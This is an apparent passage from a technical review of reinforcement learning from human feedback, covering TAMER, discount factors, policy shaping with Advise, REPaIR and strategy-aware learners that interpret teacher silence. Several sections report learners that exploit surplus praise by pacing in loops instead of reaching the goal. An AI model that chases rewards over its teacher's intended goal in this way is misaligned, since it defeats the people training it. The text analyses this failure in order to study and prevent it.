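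Knox and Stone call the feedback a reward, but TAMER uses it more like a Q-value. Its successes provide little evidence about whether people's feedback is a reward. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, point out that a learner that maximises feedback and one that treats it as a judgement of the action will behave differently only if the maximiser takes future feedback into account, which TAMER doesn't do.

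TAMER also has no systematic way of exploring, as Karalus and Lindner note. Suppose the kitchen robot happens to stand the glass on the worktop first, and the teacher says "good". The predicted feedback for the worktop is now above zero, while the prediction for the untried cupboard is still zero, so the robot will keep choosing the worktop. Silence won't necessarily change this, because in one version of the algorithm no response counts as a 0, which pulls the prediction down towards zero but never below it. The teacher would have to start scolding an action they had praised, and TAMER would treat the scolding as contradicting the earlier praise and average the two. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a robot that unlearned its training under TAMER because the algorithm does not allow for praise that tapers off.

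### Looking further ahead

Ignoring the future also makes more work for the teacher. A TAMER learner learns what to do in each situation but not what the goal is. If someone blocks the usual route, the learner has no reason to look for another, and the teacher must praise and scold it again along the detour. A learner that understood that the teacher wanted it at the charger could plan the detour itself.

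Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, therefore tested how far ahead a learner can usefully look. They noticed that nearly all earlier researchers using human reward had chosen much lower discount factors (γ) than usual. Researchers rarely set γ below 0.9 for pre-programmed rewards, but the designers of the chat agent Cobot used 0.7 and others used 0.75. One group used 0.99 to train a simulated prosthetic arm, but their learner acted every five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13% of its value.

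In the corridor, pacing stops being worthwhile once γ falls below about 0.82, because the next round of praise is then worth too little to outweigh the scolding that comes first.

For their main experiments, Knox and Stone combined TAMER's prediction of the teacher's feedback with a planning method that recalculated the value of every state about forty times per move. The resulting algorithm, VI-TAMER, adapted to changes in the feedback almost immediately, so poor performance could not be attributed to poor planning. People trained it through a web browser to cross a 30-tile maze whose shortest route took 19 moves, pressing one key to reward it and another to punish it.

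When each attempt ended at the goal, performance was best with a low discount factor γ and fell sharply as γ approached 1. Knox and Stone found that 86.6% of trainers had created positive circuits, which are loops of behaviour that earn net positive reward. Among the learners with high γ, those that performed well had received the most negative feedback. This fits the explanation that people generally give so much praise that a learner maximising reward can earn more by continuing than by reaching the goal.

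Knox and Stone then changed only what happened when the learner reached the goal. They put it back at the start and let the task continue, so that reaching the goal no longer cut off later praise. Learners now generally did well at every discount below 1, including 0.99. Knox and Stone describe this as the first successful case of learning from human reward while giving heavy weight to future reward.

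This works in the corridor because, if the robot returns to the start each time it reaches the charger, it can walk forward for ever and earn +1 on every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The teacher's feedback still gives pacing a positive total, but at most about 26, so the robot now does better by going through the goal.

Two further tests using the same training data suggested that learners with a high γ had learned more about where the goal was, which could help them if the maze changed. But the remedy has limits, because VI-TAMER could update the whole maze at once, which is impossible in a large task. When Knox and Stone used learners that mostly updated the states near their current position, as many practical algorithms do, the surplus of praise caused problems even in the continuing task. These learners could settle for nearby praise before discovering that the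 route through the goal was better.

An expert teacher may be able to avoid the problem by giving different feedback. Li and colleagues tested a TAMER learner that plans by searching ahead, in a maze of the same size, with discounts from 0 to 0.99. It reached the best policy at every discount tested, even though each attempt ended at the goal. However, one of the researchers did all the training and continued each session until the learner succeeded. Between 75% and 82% of the feedback was negative. Someone who knew how a maximiser responds to praise might teach this way, but Ho and colleagues' participants taught their dogs very differently.

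### Deep TAMER and what followed

The original TAMER relied on hand-chosen features, which limited it to fairly simple tasks. In 2017, Warnell and colleagues replaced its weighted sum of features with a deep neural network and called the result Deep TAMER. The network has a shared set of layers and a separate output for each action. It learns more from each button press because past feedback is stored in a replay buffer and used for training repeatedly. With fifteen minutes of a person's feedback, Deep TAMER learned to play the Atari game Bowling better than people do, at a time when standard deep reinforcement learning performed poorly on that game.

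TAMER assumes that the teacher's standards stay the same, and the replay buffer makes this assumption more important. Praise from the first minute of training remains in the buffer and keeps shaping the network, even if the teacher has since raised their standards.

Researchers have since combined TAMER with deep Q-learning, in which a network learns Q-values from the task's own reward. Karalus and Lindner's version learns from human feedback alone, but each signal carries more information. A teacher who disapproves of an action can also say which action would have been better, or in which state the same action would have been right. This sped up learning in three simulated tasks, especially at the start. In these tests, a trained program stood in for the human teacher. Karalus and Lindner made it skip some responses and give others at random, but its judgements did not depend on how the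 learner had been behaving.

### Where treating feedback as reward has worked

Despite these problems, people have successfully trained many agents with human reward. Knox and Stone list agents that learned Tetris, pole balancing and a simulated cooking task, as well as several real and simulated robots. Most of these agents maximised only near-term reward.

The largest study of TAMER took place at a science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained an agent to play a version of Super Mario. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, filmed the visitors as they pressed keys to reward or punish the agent, then trained a model to predict the key presses from the visitors' faces. In a simulation, an agent could learn from these predictions alone, so a TAMER learner may not always need key presses.

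Feedback can also help when the task has a reward of its own. Thomaz and Breazeal (2008) added people's feedback to the task's reward in their cooking simulation, and the agent learned faster than without the feedback. The task's reward still encourages the learner to finish, but the corridor example shows that it must be large enough to outweigh the praise available along the way. Action biasing and control sharing avoid this risk by using the feedback to influence the choice of action without changing the reward.

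A positive reward cycle can also occur only if the learner can return to an earlier state. In the usual fine-tuning of a language model, each attempt is a single answer, so the model cannot collect praise by repeating a cycle of states. It can still learn to write whatever its teachers mistakenly reward, but that results from their errors of judgement and would happen even if the model maximised only immediate reward.

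## Feedback read as a label on the right action

When a teacher says "good", they may mean only that the learner did the right thing. A learner that interprets the remark this way has no reason to collect more praise. It counts how often the teacher has called each action right or wrong in each state, and uses those counts the next time it chooses an action in that state. This approach is called policy shaping. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) set it out in *Policy Shaping*, with an algorithm named Advise.

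### From labels to probabilities

Advise assumes that the teacher knows the best action but some labels are wrong. Each label of "right" or "wrong" is correct with probability C, the teacher's consistency, and one mistake does not make another more likely.

Suppose the teacher has called an action right r times and wrong w times. If the action is optimal, the probability of those labels is proportional to C^r × (1 − C)^w. If it isn't, the "wrong" labels are the correct ones, and the probability is proportional to (1 − C)^r × C^w. Before any feedback, Advise gives the action an even chance of being optimal. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives a result that depends only on the surplus D = r − w:

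P(optimal) = C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

An action with three more "right" labels than "wrong" ones is optimal with probability 0.985 if C is 0.8, but only 0.65 if C is 0.55. Each extra "right" label multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C), which is 4 for the more consistent teacher and about 1.2 for the other. The less consistent teacher would need a surplus of 21 "right" labels to reach 0.985. If C is 0.5, the labels are random and don't change the probability.

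This formula judges each action separately, so several actions in the same state can all be optimal. Griffith and colleagues mostly used a version in which the teacher has exactly one best action in mind. An action is then best only if all the others are not, and its probability under the feedback policy π_F is

π_F(a) ∝ C^(D for action a) × (1 − C)^(sum of D for all other actions)

The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. A "right" for one action now also lowers the probability of the others, so the learner learns more from each label. If the kitchen robot puts the glass in the cupboard and a teacher with a C of 0.8 says "right", the cupboard's probability rises from 1/3 to 2/3.

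### Combining the labels with experience

Griffith and colleagues designed Advise for tasks that also have their own reward. Their learner used Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution for each Q-value instead of a single estimate. By sampling from these distributions many times and counting how often each action comes out on top, the learner estimates how likely each action is to be the best. This gives a second policy, π_R, and the learner multiplies the two:

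π(a) ∝ π_R(a) × π_F(a)

Suppose the kitchen robot's own experience gives the sink a probability of 0.1, the worktop 0.5 and the cupboard 0.4. The teacher, with a C of 0.8, has said "wrong" once about the worktop. That label divides the worktop's weight by 4. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.16, 0.20 and 0.64, so the robot now usually chooses the cupboard, although the teacher has never praised that choice.

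In the published NIPS (now NeurIPS) reviews of *Policy Shaping*, one reviewer objected that multiplying the two policies gives them equal weight even when one is less reliable. Griffith and colleagues replied that each policy's probabilities already reflect its uncertainty. If C is close to 0.5, for example, π_F is nearly flat and multiplying by it changes almost nothing. The reply is right as long as both policies represent their uncertainty accurately. But Bayesian Q-learning's uncertainty estimates tend to shrink too quickly, and the team had to correct for this with an exploration setting tuned by hand for each game.

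Because the feedback is never added to the reward, it cannot create a positive reward cycle, so the robot in the corridor gets no extra reward for going back to be praised again.

### Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three other ways of adding feedback to the same learner. All three turn "right" and "wrong" into positive and negative numbers and use an influence weight, B, which rises when an action receives feedback and otherwise slowly decays.

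- **Reward shaping** adds B times the feedback to the task's reward.
- **Action biasing** leaves the reward alone and adds B times the feedback to the Q-value, but only at the moment of choosing an action.
- **Control sharing** takes the action with the best feedback with probability B (or always, if B is above 1), and otherwise lets the learner choose as usual.

Knox and Stone had earlier tried eight ways of combining feedback with reward, and action biasing and control sharing had consistently done best.

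Pac-Man had to eat two pellets on a five-by-five grid while avoiding one ghost, and Frogger had to cross a four-by-four grid with two cars and two water hazards. Winning earned 500 points and dying lost 500. A person marked the best action in every state in advance, and a program then simulated the teacher, responding with probability L and giving the correct label with probability C. Each score below is the total reward over 300 games, relative to the same learner without feedback and scaled to the maximum possible, so zero means that feedback made no difference.

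| Teacher | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (L = 1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Often wrong (L = 1, C = 0.55) | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0 |
| Often silent (L = 0.1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
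| Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

(The paper's own table appears to print the L and C values for the "often wrong" and "often silent" teachers the wrong way round. The values here follow its text and its learning curves.)

Advise scored highest in six of the eight comparisons. Action biasing scored higher in Frogger with the often-wrong teacher, but by less than the spread between runs. It beat Advise more clearly in Pac-Man with the moderate teacher, where reward shaping also scored slightly higher than Advise. The Pac-Man result matters because the moderate teacher, who responds half the time and is right 80% of the time, is probably the most realistic of the four. Griffith and colleagues suggest that action biasing generally gives feedback too much influence, but that this teacher responded often enough for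 the extra influence to help.

Advise stands out for avoiding harm. With the often-wrong teacher, it did about as well as a learner without feedback, while control sharing did very badly in Pac-Man. One label is enough to raise B to 1, so control sharing chose actions based on labels that were barely better than chance. Reward shaping led to cycles, as its critics would predict. In Frogger, any feedback reward above 1 could trap the learner in an endless loop, and in Pac-Man the learner moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until the ghost came close.

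The comparison slightly favored Advise, though, because it had the true value of C in every case, while the team tuned the other methods for the ideal teacher and kept those settings for the rest. When the team varied the size of action biasing's feedback reward, a large reward helped with the moderate teacher in Pac-Man but severely hurt performance with the often-wrong one. Action biasing therefore needs retuning for each teacher, whereas Advise needs only the right C. The other methods' settings also depend on the size of the task. In a larger Frogger with 33,360 states, Advise still helped, but the other three methods made almost no difference because B decayed long before the learner had finished learning.

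### Human teachers and more than one good action

The simulated teacher's design guaranteed that two of Advise's assumptions held. Its mistakes were independent, and it recognized only one best action in each state. When a state had several best actions, Griffith and colleagues subtracted 10 points from the reward for all but one.

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) tested the algorithm on feedback from 26 volunteers. The volunteers watched recorded games of Pac-Man on two boards and pressed one key for "correct action" and another for "bad action". Pac-Man paused after each move, so it was clear which action a key press referred to. The team then trained a separate learner for 1,000 games on each person's labels, using the formula that judges each action separately and setting C to 0.7 for everyone. They also had a simulated teacher, which had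 learned one policy that always won, label the same recordings.

People's labels helped the learners more than the simulated teacher's did, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Without feedback, learners averaged 426 points per game on one board and 354 on the other. The simulated teacher's labels raised these averages to 444 and 372, and the people's labels raised them to 462 and 413. The simulated teacher had marked good moves as bad because they belonged to a different winning strategy from its own, whereas people tended to approve of any sensible strategy.

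So insisting on one best action can harm learning more than human error does, at least in a game with several ways to win. Griffith and colleagues argued in their reply to the reviewers that labelling two actions as right would only slow learning, since both would still become more likely than the rest. That argument holds for a teacher who praises both actions, but not for one who, like this simulated teacher, calls the alternative wrong.

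The experiment doesn't fully support Cederborg and colleagues' conclusion that the algorithm's assumptions about people are reasonable. They didn't compare policy shaping with a learner that used the volunteers' labels as rewards, so the results show that policy shaping works with human feedback but not that it works better than other methods. The volunteers also judged recordings, so they couldn't react to a learner that was improving. They gave no feedback on about 30% of the moves, and Advise treats that silence as no information.

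### Estimating how reliable the teacher is

In these experiments the researchers set C themselves, but with a real teacher someone has to guess it. Griffith and colleagues tried wrong guesses with a teacher whose true C was 0.8. A guess of 0.55 wasted nearly all the feedback. A guess of 1 sped up learning in both games, but the researchers warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare. Small differences in the true value can matter too. In the simulations of *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), learners did about as well with advice that was right 80% of the time as with no advice, but when it was right 95% of the time they came close to learners with perfect advice.

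A learner can also estimate C while it learns. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) does this for several teachers at once. The method starts with a provisional C for each teacher and combines it with the teacher's labels and the learner's own policy to estimate how likely each labelled action is to be optimal. It uses those probabilities to calculate what share of the teacher's labels were probably correct, takes that share as the new C, and repeats the calculation until C settles.

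In a test with eight simulated teachers, whose true consistency (C) ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, the estimates converged on the right values. The learner did clearly better than one that assumed a C of 0.8 for everyone. A teacher with a C of 0.2 was about as useful as one with a C of 0.8, because when someone who is wrong four times out of five calls an action right, that is good evidence that it was a mistake.

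This works because the task's reward provides an independent check. Without that check, when there are only two actions, a teacher who is always right gives the same labels as one who has the opposite goal and is always wrong. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) examines a similar ambiguity in learning from comparisons, where the learner has to infer the reward and each teacher's reliability together.

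*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) improves the estimation method and lets the learner request labels, after each attempt, for the actions it is least sure are optimal. The team tested this on a simulator of type 1 diabetes, in which the learner doses insulin to keep blood glucose within a healthy range. For a simulated adult, glucose stayed in range 61% of the time without feedback, 80% with feedback on randomly chosen actions and 89% with feedback on the uncertain ones. In a taxi game with many acceptable routes, choosing which actions to ask about made almost no difference. The teachers were again programs. Using a teacher's true C, when it was known, worked better than estimating it.

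Another option is to ask teachers how certain they are. Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, let advisers rate states from −2 to +2 and attach a degree of uncertainty to each rating. They represent an opinion as belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1, and convert it to a probability b + a × u, where a is the probability before any advice. For example, if b = 0.6, u = 0.3 and a = 0.25, the probability is 0.675. Even uncertain advice substantially improved learning. This method lets reliability vary from one part of the task to another, but confident teachers can still be wrong, and Griffith and colleagues point out that a teacher's confidence is not the same as their consistency.

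### Mistakes that repeat

Advise multiplies the odds for every label because it treats each one as independent evidence. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation, since someone who has misjudged an action once is more likely to misjudge it again.

If a teacher wrongly favours the worktop and says so eleven times, Advise with C at 0.8 puts the odds that the worktop is right at 4¹¹ to 1, or about four million to one. But the eleven labels express a single opinion, which would justify odds of only 4 to 1. Adding teachers helps only if they don't share the misconception, because the methods for several teachers also multiply the odds.

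Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2020) deal with repeated mistakes in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*. They point out that errors often depend on the situation. For example, a teacher who doesn't know how far a robot's arm can bend will give bad feedback near its limits and good feedback elsewhere. Their method, REPaIR, checks each piece of feedback against the task's reward before passing it to an algorithm such as Advise. For every action that has received feedback, it records the highest total reward of any attempt that included that action, scaled from 0 (the lowest total on record) to 1 (the highest). Praise for the action gets that number as its trust score, and criticism gets 1 minus the number. REPaIR keeps feedback with a high score, discards anything in between, and reverses feedback with a very low score, so criticism of an action that was part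 of the best attempt so far becomes praise.

The team tested it on a simulated sorting task with a teacher who was always right in some states and always wrong in the others. They compared Advise plus REPaIR, with C fixed at 0.8, against Advise alone with ten values of C. When the teacher was right in 40% of the states, REPaIR beat all ten, as one might expect, since no single value of C can describe a teacher whose accuracy depends on the state. At all the other accuracy levels, it matched or beat most of them.

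That result is weaker than it sounds because half of the ten values were below 0.5, which makes the learner do the opposite of what the teacher recommends. Beating those settings when the teacher is perfect, for example, shows little. REPaIR did better than learning without feedback only when the teacher was right in at least 60% of the states. When a real robot learned to grasp a cup with a camera system as the teacher, REPaIR had the highest average score, but five runs per method were too few to show a significant difference.

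### Larger tasks

Counting labels works only if the learner returns to the same state often enough to collect several. A robot arm with continuously varying joint angles may never be in exactly the same state twice. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, therefore replaced the counts with a neural network that predicts the probability y that each action is optimal, so that a label in one state also affects similar ones. They call the method Deep Policy Shaping. When the teacher says "right", the network adjusts itself to reduce

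loss = −log(C × y + (1 − C) × (1 − y))

When the teacher says "wrong", C and 1 − C swap places in the formula. Suppose the network gives an action a 99% probability of being bad and the teacher calls it right. A network that treated every label as correct would have a loss of 4.6. With C at 0.8, the loss is only 1.6, because the formula allows for the chance that the teacher made a mistake.

Wei and colleagues tested Deep Policy Shaping on a simulated arm reaching for a target, with a simulated teacher that called an action right if its Q-value was within 2.5% of the best. They compared it with deep Q-learning alone and with DQN-TAMER, which combines deep Q-learning with TAMER. Because tuning an algorithm on hours of human feedback is impractical, they averaged each method over 100 random settings. With perfect labels, Deep Policy Shaping did significantly better than both alternatives. When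 a quarter of the labels were wrong, its lead was no longer significant. When 40% were wrong, it did about as well as deep Q-learning alone, while DQN-TAMER did significantly worse. Deep Policy Shaping was also given the true value of C, and it gradually reduced the influence of feedback to keep the network from relying on bad labels, which requires a decay setting of the kind Advise was meant to avoid.

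Poole and Lee (2026) apply the same idea to imitation learning in *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*. They train a policy to imitate recorded demonstrations, some good and some poor, with feedback on particular actions in the poor ones. If the feedback on an action is negative, they divide that action's probability by a number β. If it is positive, they divide the probability of every other action by β. They then rescale the probabilities and train the policy towards the result. Advise makes the same adjustment when it assumes one best action, but with C/(1 − C) in place of β. The researchers choose β themselves rather than estimating it from the teacher's reliability.

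Poole and Lee measured how often the trained policies entered hazards or exceeded speed limits that the designers had set, and found that the method reduced these violations by up to 98%. It also did better than alternatives that treated the feedback as a reward or used it to rank pieces of behaviour. A person gave the feedback in the navigation tasks, and a program generated it in the others.

When many actions are possible, telling the learner that one was "wrong" rules out very little. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the teacher say how to improve the action, for instance "more to the left". A network learns to predict these cues and then adjusts the learner's proposed actions without asking the teacher again. This method needed about a fifth as many labels as right-or-wrong feedback in a billiards game, and close to a tenth as many for a walking robot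 finding its way. Simulated teachers gave the cues in both comparisons, and a person gave them only for the final test on a real robot.

### Teachers who stop praising on purpose

Another NIPS reviewer worried about how Advise would cope with people who are inconsistent for good reasons. In what psychologists call successive approximation, a trainer teaching a rat to pull a chain first rewards it for going near the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. The trainer deliberately stops rewarding each step once the rat is ready for the next. The reviewer noted that an expert might well teach this way.

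Under Advise, the early praise is a mistake. Suppose the kitchen robot starts by leaving glasses in the sink, and the teacher says "right" the first three times it uses the worktop, intending to ask for the cupboard later. With C at 0.8, the labels alone give the worktop a probability of 97% and the cupboard 1.5%. The robot will eventually try the cupboard, which is an improvement on TAMER, but only about once in 66 attempts. If the teacher then stops praising the worktop, its count stays at three and the probabilities don't change. The cupboard needs four "right" labels before the robot prefers it.

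Griffith and colleagues replied that feedback in Advise is meant to guide exploration. Praise for going near the chain leads the learner to spend time there, and once the praise stops, what it has learned from the task's reward takes over. This is a good answer when the task has a reward. The kitchen robot would learn from the reward that the cupboard is worth 8 and the worktop 5, and its own estimates would in time outweigh the three labels. But people often teach by feedback because nobody can write down a reward, and then the learner has only the labels. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020) note in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* that policy shaping needs a teacher who knows a near-optimal policy. The rat's trainer meets this requirement but deliberately praises other actions.

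Estimating C could make matters worse. As the robot learns from the task's reward that the cupboard is best, the teacher's early praise for the worktop starts to look like errors. The estimate of C falls, and the robot gives less weight to all the teacher's labels, including the later, correct ones.

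## Feedback read as a message from a teacher with a strategy

When the kitchen robot's teacher stops praising its work on the worktop, Advise learns nothing, because it ignores silence. A human learner would probably notice. Whether silence signals approval or disapproval depends on the teacher's feedback strategy, meaning when they tend to praise, scold or stay silent. Many dog trainers often give treats and rarely punish, so a dog that gets no treat has probably made a mistake. A driving instructor may speak only to correct errors, in which case silence means the learner is driving correctly.

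*Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) built this idea into a model of the teacher and then into two learning algorithms.

### What silence is worth

In the model, the teacher first judges whether an action was right, and misjudges it with probability e. After an action that seemed right, the teacher stays silent with probability m+ and otherwise praises it. After one that seemed wrong, the teacher stays silent with probability m− and otherwise scolds. The values of m+ and m− describe the teacher's strategy, and together with e they give the probability of each response:

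| Response | If the action is right | If the action is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | (1 − e)(1 − m+) | e(1 − m+) |
| Scolding | e(1 − m−) | (1 − e)(1 − m−) |
| Silence | (1 − e)m+ + e × m− | e × m+ + (1 − e)m− |

A teacher who praises freely and rarely scolds might have e = 0.05, m+ = 0.1 and m− = 0.9. Silence then follows a right action with probability 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14, and a wrong one with probability 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86, so it is about 6 times as likely after a wrong action. If m+ and m− swap values, silence is about 6 times as likely after a right action. If they are equal, silence is equally likely after either and carries no information.

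Suppose the kitchen robot starts out treating the sink, the worktop and the cupboard as equally likely places for the glass. It tries the sink and then the worktop, and this teacher stays silent both times. That silence alone raises the cupboard's probability from 33% to 75%.

Silence can also undo earlier praise. Each "good" multiplies the odds in favour of the worktop by 19, and each silence divides them by about 6, so five silences outweigh three words of praise. The robot would then try something else, which it might never do under TAMER. But, like Advise, it would have to treat all three words of praise as mistakes.

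The odds of 19 to 1 come from (1 − e)/e and don't depend on m+ or m−, so in this model "good" is equally strong evidence whether the teacher gives feedback rarely or often. The model can't represent a teacher who praises every partly correct attempt, because it classifies actions only as right or wrong.

### SABL and I-SABL

The first algorithm, Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL), tracks the probability that each action in each state is the one the teacher wants. All actions start out equally probable. The learner takes the most probable action and waits for a response. It then multiplies each action's probability by the chance of that response if that action were the right one, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the teacher presses several keys after one action, only the last counts, so a teacher can correct a slip at once. When m+ and m− are equal, the calculation is the same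 as in the single-best-action version of Advise, with C = 1 − e.

SABL needs the values of m+ and m− in advance. The second algorithm, I-SABL (the I stands for "inferring"), estimates them during training. Suppose a teacher's praise and scolding have already taught the robot where cups and plates go. The robot can look back at how the teacher responded to those placements. If the teacher usually praised right placements and stayed silent after wrong ones, then silence after the robot places a glass probably means that the glass is in the wrong place.

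The problem is circular, because the robot needs to know which actions were right to work out the strategy, and needs the strategy to work out which actions were right. I-SABL therefore uses expectation maximisation, a standard method that alternates between two unknowns:

1. It starts with a random guess at the right action for every state.
2. It weights every combination of m+ and m− by how well that combination would explain all the feedback so far if the guess were correct.
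3. Using those weights, it picks a new action for each state, the one with the highest score.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the choices stop changing.

An action's score depends on how often the teacher has praised it, scolded it and stayed silent about it in that state:

score = α × (praise − scoldings) + β × silences

The number α is always positive, while β is negative if silence seems to follow wrong actions and positive if it seems to follow right ones. If the learner were certain that its teacher was the free-praising one described above, α would be ln 19, or about 2.9, and β would be ln(0.14/0.86), or about −1.8. A silence would then count against an action about 60% as much as a scolding. Before any feedback arrives, every strategy is equally likely and β is zero.

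### The strategies people use

Loftin and colleagues studied how people give feedback by asking volunteers to train a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a field. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of 12 points around the edge of the screen, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The volunteers could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing, and they ended the session when they chose. The team later ran similar sessions with paid online workers, and in some of them replaced the dog with a robot, a snake or an arrow.

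They classified each session by whether the teacher had responded to more than half of the right actions and whether the teacher had responded to more than half of the wrong ones. The last column adds up the first three paid studies. For those studies, they reported only sessions where the learner got at least half the positions right.

| Strategy | Responds to most right actions | Responds to most wrong actions | Volunteer sessions | Paid sessions |
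|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Yes | Yes | 93 | 446 |
| Reward-focused | Yes | No | 125 | 59 |
| Punishment-focused | No | Yes | 6 | 4 |
| Inactive | No | No | 3 | 10 |

The two groups differ a great deal. The team recruited some of the 105 volunteers through dog-training communities, and in the first volunteer study people with more experience training dogs were more likely to be reward-focused. The volunteers' figures therefore probably overstate how common reward-focused teaching is. The paid workers earned a bonus if their learner reached 90% accuracy, which may have encouraged them to respond to everything, so their figures may understate it.

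The learner's appearance made no significant difference to the paid workers' strategies. In later sessions the dog cried out when punished, and somewhat more workers avoided punishing it, but this difference wasn't significant either. Loftin and colleagues conclude that such features influenced people's choices, but their tests don't support this.

Teachers made few mistakes. The estimated error rate, e, was 0.085 for the volunteers and 0.034 in one of the paid studies. These estimates cover only explicit responses, since nobody can tell whether a silence was a mistake. The right answer was also obvious, because the dog only had to run towards the rat. Error rates are likely to be higher in harder tasks.

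Both algorithms assume a teacher keeps to one strategy. In the first volunteer study, 84.7% of sessions showed the same strategy in both halves. The most common change, in 6.9% of sessions, was from reward-focused to balanced. One participant described leaving early mistakes unpunished because the dog was new to the task, then punishing mistakes once it had learned. With a teacher like that, an unpunished action is probably correct late in the session but may well be wrong early on.

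### Whether interpreting silence helps

The first study also compared SABL with two learners that converted feedback to +1 or −1 and took the action with the highest average. One ignored silence, much as TAMER does, and the other counted it as zero. SABL learned the right move for all 12 positions in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for the other two.

Silence cannot explain this large difference. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, an earlier account of the same experiments, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues report setting both m+ and m− to 0.1, so SABL ignored silence too. The numeric learners added up repeated key presses, while SABL kept only the last one, and the study doesn't show how much this mattered. The result fits Ho and colleagues' finding that people train a learner more easily if it treats feedback as evidence, but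 it does not test the idea of strategies.

The second volunteer study did test it, by comparing I-SABL with the same version of SABL. I-SABL learned all 12 positions in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL. The two were about equally quick to get half or three-quarters of the positions right. That makes sense, because I-SABL has to learn something from explicit feedback before it can interpret silence.

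This is good evidence that silence can be useful, but the conditions favored I-SABL. Three-quarters of these sessions began with a reward-focused strategy, under which silence is most informative and SABL has the least to learn from. Most of the paid workers responded to both right and wrong actions, so I-SABL would probably have gained less with them. In simulations with a balanced teacher, I-SABL did about as well as SABL, so inferring the strategy seems to do little harm.

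### Assuming the wrong strategy

Loftin and colleagues used simulated teachers to test how SABL performs when it assumes the wrong teaching strategy. The learner moved around a 15-by-15 grid and had to identify which of 192 tasks the teacher was teaching. Each task combined one of 48 goal squares with a rule about which of two kinds of obstacle to avoid. The figures are the average number of steps the learner took to identify the task.

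| Teacher's strategy | I-SABL | SABL assuming balanced | SABL assuming reward-focused | SABL assuming punishment-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | Usually failed |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | Usually failed | 51 |

A learner that assumes the opposite of its teacher's strategy does very badly, because it treats silence after a mistake as approval. If the kitchen robot wrongly assumes that its teacher speaks only to scold, then after two silences about the worktop it assigns a 95% probability to the worktop being right and has no reason to try the cupboard. I-SABL avoided this problem, but in an easy setting, since it only had to choose among three strategies and the teacher always followed one of them exactly.

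Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, argue that it is safer for a learner not to assume that people are teaching strategically. They studied demonstrations, where a "literal" person simply does the task well and a "pedagogic" person chooses the demonstration that reveals most about it. They proved that a literal learner with a pedagogic teacher does at least as well as a pedagogic learner with a literal teacher. The pedagogic teacher adapts to the literal learner, so that pair does at least as well as two literal ones. Two literal ones in turn do at least as well as a pedagogic learner with a literal teacher, because the literal learner is by definition the best one for a literal teacher. In data from 60 people, the literal learner did slightly better than the pedagogic one even when people were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't significant.

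The simulated feedback shows the opposite pattern. A learner that wrongly assumed a reward-focused strategy needed 67 steps with a balanced teacher, while one that wrongly assumed a balanced strategy needed 153 with a reward-focused teacher. This is consistent with the proof, which assumes that the teacher's strategy helps a learner that knows nothing about strategies, as a pedagogic demonstration does. A reward-focused teacher replaces scoldings with silence, which gives such a learner less information than a scolding would.

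Telling teachers how a learner will interpret their silence may not make them use silence that way. Cederborg and colleagues tested this with their 26 Pac-Man volunteers. After a first round of labelling, they told half the group that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Learners did better when they counted silence as approval, even with labels from the people who had been told the opposite.

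People may strongly tend to give no feedback on good moves. But the recorded moves were also better than random ones, so a learner could benefit from favouring them whatever the volunteers meant. When the team marked every move as good, without using anyone's feedback, learners did significantly better than when it marked every move as bad.

### When one action leads to another

In the rat game, the dog's move had no effect on where the next rat appeared, so each response concerned a single choice. In *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, Peng, Loftin and colleagues gave 30 online workers a longer task. The workers trained a virtual dog to walk through coloured rooms and push objects, following commands such as "move the red bag to the blue room". The learner used a version of SABL that infers the teacher's goal and counts an action as right if no other move would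 serve that goal better. Feedback in one room therefore also helps the learner in the others.

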